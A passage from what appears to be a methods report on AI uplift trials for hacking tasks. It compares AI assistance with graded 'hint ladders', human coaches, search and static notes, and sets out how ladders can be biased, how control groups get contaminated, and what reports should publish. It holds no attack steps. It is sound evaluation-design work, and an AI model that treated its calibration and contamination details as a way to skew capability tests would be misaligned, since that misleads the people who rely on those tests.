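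The author could also tune the ladder to favor a result. A company that wants its model to look weak could write a generous level 1, so that the AI ranks below it, while a critic could write a vague level 3 that the AI easily beats. This is a serious risk because level numbers are easy to quote and few readers will check the hints themselves. The author should therefore have no stake in the result and should finish the hints before any AI group starts. The researchers should publish each level's success rate next to its number. Hints that a training platform wrote for its own learners are less open to suspicion of bias, though they may be poorly graded. The control and walkthrough groups also give fixed points at either end of the ladder, which an author has less freedom to manipulate.

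A hint arm serves to describe the size of the AI's effect, so it doesn't have to resemble a real attack, where no official hints are available. The unassisted control group is still needed to estimate what attackers could do without AI. The lack of realism is a reason not to use a hint level as a safety limit. An AI that helps only as much as level 1 could still be dangerous if many would-be attackers lack only the name of the right tool.

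Some members of a control group with internet access might find a published walkthrough, which would put them at level 4 and shrink the AI's advantage. The AI group can also get a published solution through the model if it has web access or the solution was in its training data. Researchers should use unpublished tasks, search for existing solutions beforehand and log the pages participants visit.

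Researchers also have to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours. The experts in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to breaking the rules. The hint groups need the same controls, because a participant who secretly uses a chatbot along with a hint may do much better than one with the hint alone.

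### Other yardsticks

Researchers could compare AI with other kinds of help. Paskov and colleagues found that existing studies give control groups access to anything from basic internet search to human experts.

| Yardstick | Main advantage | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Human coach | Responds to the person's own mistakes, as an AI does | Expensive, and varies between coaches |
| Internet search | Close to what people would use without AI | Changes over time and increasingly includes AI |
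| Static notes, such as a guide to common tools | Cheap and the same for every task | Gives only one level of help |
| Hint ladder | Gives graded help that others can read and reuse | Follows the author's route and can't respond to mistakes |

A coach is the closest match to a chatbot. If each of 170 participants had a coach for a four-hour task, the trial would need 680 hours of coaching, which another team could not reproduce exactly. Coaches may also reveal more than they intend. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) compared prepared hints with hints adapted to each person's answers in 41 participants. After a wrong answer, 31% of the adapted hints led directly to success, compared with 24% of the prepared ones. But participants reported more often that the adapted hints gave the answer away (18% compared with 15%). The differences are small,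 and the study tested science questions, not hacking.

Search works better as a baseline for every group than as a comparison treatment. If every group can use the same restricted search, the trial measures what AI or hints add to the help that people already have. An extra group with static notes would be useful, because nobody can tune the notes to a particular task. If people with a ten-page guide to common tools do as well as people with AI, the AI is probably supplying general knowledge. Researchers could then add a small group with a coach to test how much of any advantage the AI has over the notes comes from responding to individual mistakes.

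The hint ladder is the best choice for a single standard of comparison, because it is the only one of the four options with several levels that another team can reproduce.

### What a report should publish

One of the experts complained to Paskov and colleagues that reports on AI models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam. Medical researchers have a standard list of what to report. The latest version, by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, asks for enough detail to repeat both the treatment and the comparison. Applied to hint arms, it would cover the following:

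| What to publish | What to include |
|---|---|
| Hint text | Every level for every task, the time limit, what people could search and the rule for releasing hints |
| Calibration data | Success rates at each level, the number and skills of the people tested, and the changes made after the pilot |
| Exposure logs | Which hints each person saw and when, AI messages and refusals, and any help from staff |
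| Preset analysis | The main outcome, the assumptions behind the sample size, who counts in which group and the method for calculating the hint level |

Hopewell and colleagues distinguish the planned treatment from the one delivered, and researchers running a hint trial should do the same. If they planned to show everyone level 2 but a fault hid it from a tenth of the group, readers need to know. Researchers should register the analysis before collecting data and list any later changes with their reasons.

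Publishing the text also makes the tasks harder to reuse, since future participants and AI models could find the solutions. A reasonable compromise is to publish complete ladders for some tasks and keep similar ones private for later trials. An independent reviewer should confirm that the private hints follow the same rules. If a walkthrough describes a weakness that real systems still have, the researchers should withhold its commands until those systems have a fix.
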